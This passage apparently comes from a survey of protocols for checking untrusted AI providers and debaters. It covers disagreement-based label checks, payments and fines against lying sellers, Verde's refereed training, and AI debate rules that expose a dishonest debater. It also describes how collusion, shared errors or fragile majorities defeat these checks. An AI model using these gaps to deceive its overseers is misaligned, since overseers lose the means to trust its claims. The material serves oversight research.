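The hospital chooses $h_1$ without asking for the true label of any growth plate, because the sellers don't disagree about any of them. By the earlier formula, if the hospital also checked 29 random X-rays on which the sellers agree, it would have a 95% chance of including a growth plate. It would then need 30 true labels instead of one.

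Honest sellers may also disagree. If their radiologists differ on 3% of 15,000 X-rays, they will have 450 disputes even though neither seller is lying. Settling a single dispute is therefore a poor way to decide which seller to trust. For example, if a dishonest seller falsifies 1,500 labels and an honest one makes 150 mistakes on other X-rays, a random dispute goes against the honest seller 9% of the time. Settling five random disputes and trusting the seller who wins most of them lowers the chance of trusting the wrong seller to under 1%.

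A single query can still be expensive or impossible. The patient may have left the hospital before anyone notices the dispute, and a CT scan months later might not show whether the bone was broken. The sampling protocol can also pick a combination of findings that no available patient has. Couteau and colleagues mention tasks where people debate whether a correct answer exists, such as evaluations of safety, ethics and cultural appropriateness.

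### Rewards for exposing a lie

If both sellers are dishonest, the protocol guarantees nothing. They could agree in advance to give the same false labels, or one company could own both. Canetti and colleagues suggest that payments could replace the assumption of honesty. The buyer would pay well for the model it adopts and for each lie a seller exposes, and would fine any seller caught lying. If these amounts are large enough, each seller earns the most by offering its best model and avoiding any statement that its rival can disprove.

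These payments don't help when both sellers believe the same mistake. They also don't deter a company that owns both sellers, because it would pay the fine through one and collect the reward through the other.

This approach is already used commercially for known computations. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), two or more companies run the same training program. If the resulting weights differ, a referee compares hashes of their saved weights to find the first training step where they diverged, then finds the first operation in that step where they differ and repeats only that operation. If at least one company is honest, the referee accepts the correct result.

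Honest companies must get identical results, so the software fixes the order of every floating-point addition. On one type of graphics processor, this made training a language model with a billion weights take 67% longer. Two companies together therefore do about 3.3 times the computation of an ordinary training run. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself, although Sable has since reduced this to about 50 times for inference.

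Each company and the referee need the training data, which makes the method awkward for confidential X-rays. Arun and colleagues also say that the companies must be unlikely to collude or to fail together, as they might if they used the same data centre. The companies must be paid for taking part in disputes as well as for the training.

Canonne and colleagues study two sellers without assuming that either is honest. Each seller knows only its own dataset, and the two can't communicate during the protocol. Both want to convince a buyer that their datasets come from very different distributions, so that both are worth buying. As in their version with one prover, the buyer needs only a fixed number of samples. If the distributions are the same, no strategy can convince the buyer more than half the time in one run, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. But the result doesn't show which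 dataset has better labels.

Certifiable sum also needs a rival who can work out which half is false. In AI debate, where two AI systems argue and a human judges, this may be too hard. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the rival choose at random instead. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and one debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers that debater counted as support don't support it. A rival who picks one of those papers at random therefore exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time.

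If the debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false one would change the result, and a random pick might find it only one time in 50. The rival can then object that the argument is too fragile, and the debater loses. With this rule, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, whatever the other does. But a debater can't defend a true claim supported only by such a narrow majority. The approach also needs a capable and honest opponent, and *How to Avoid Debate* says it may be unrealistic to assume that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful.
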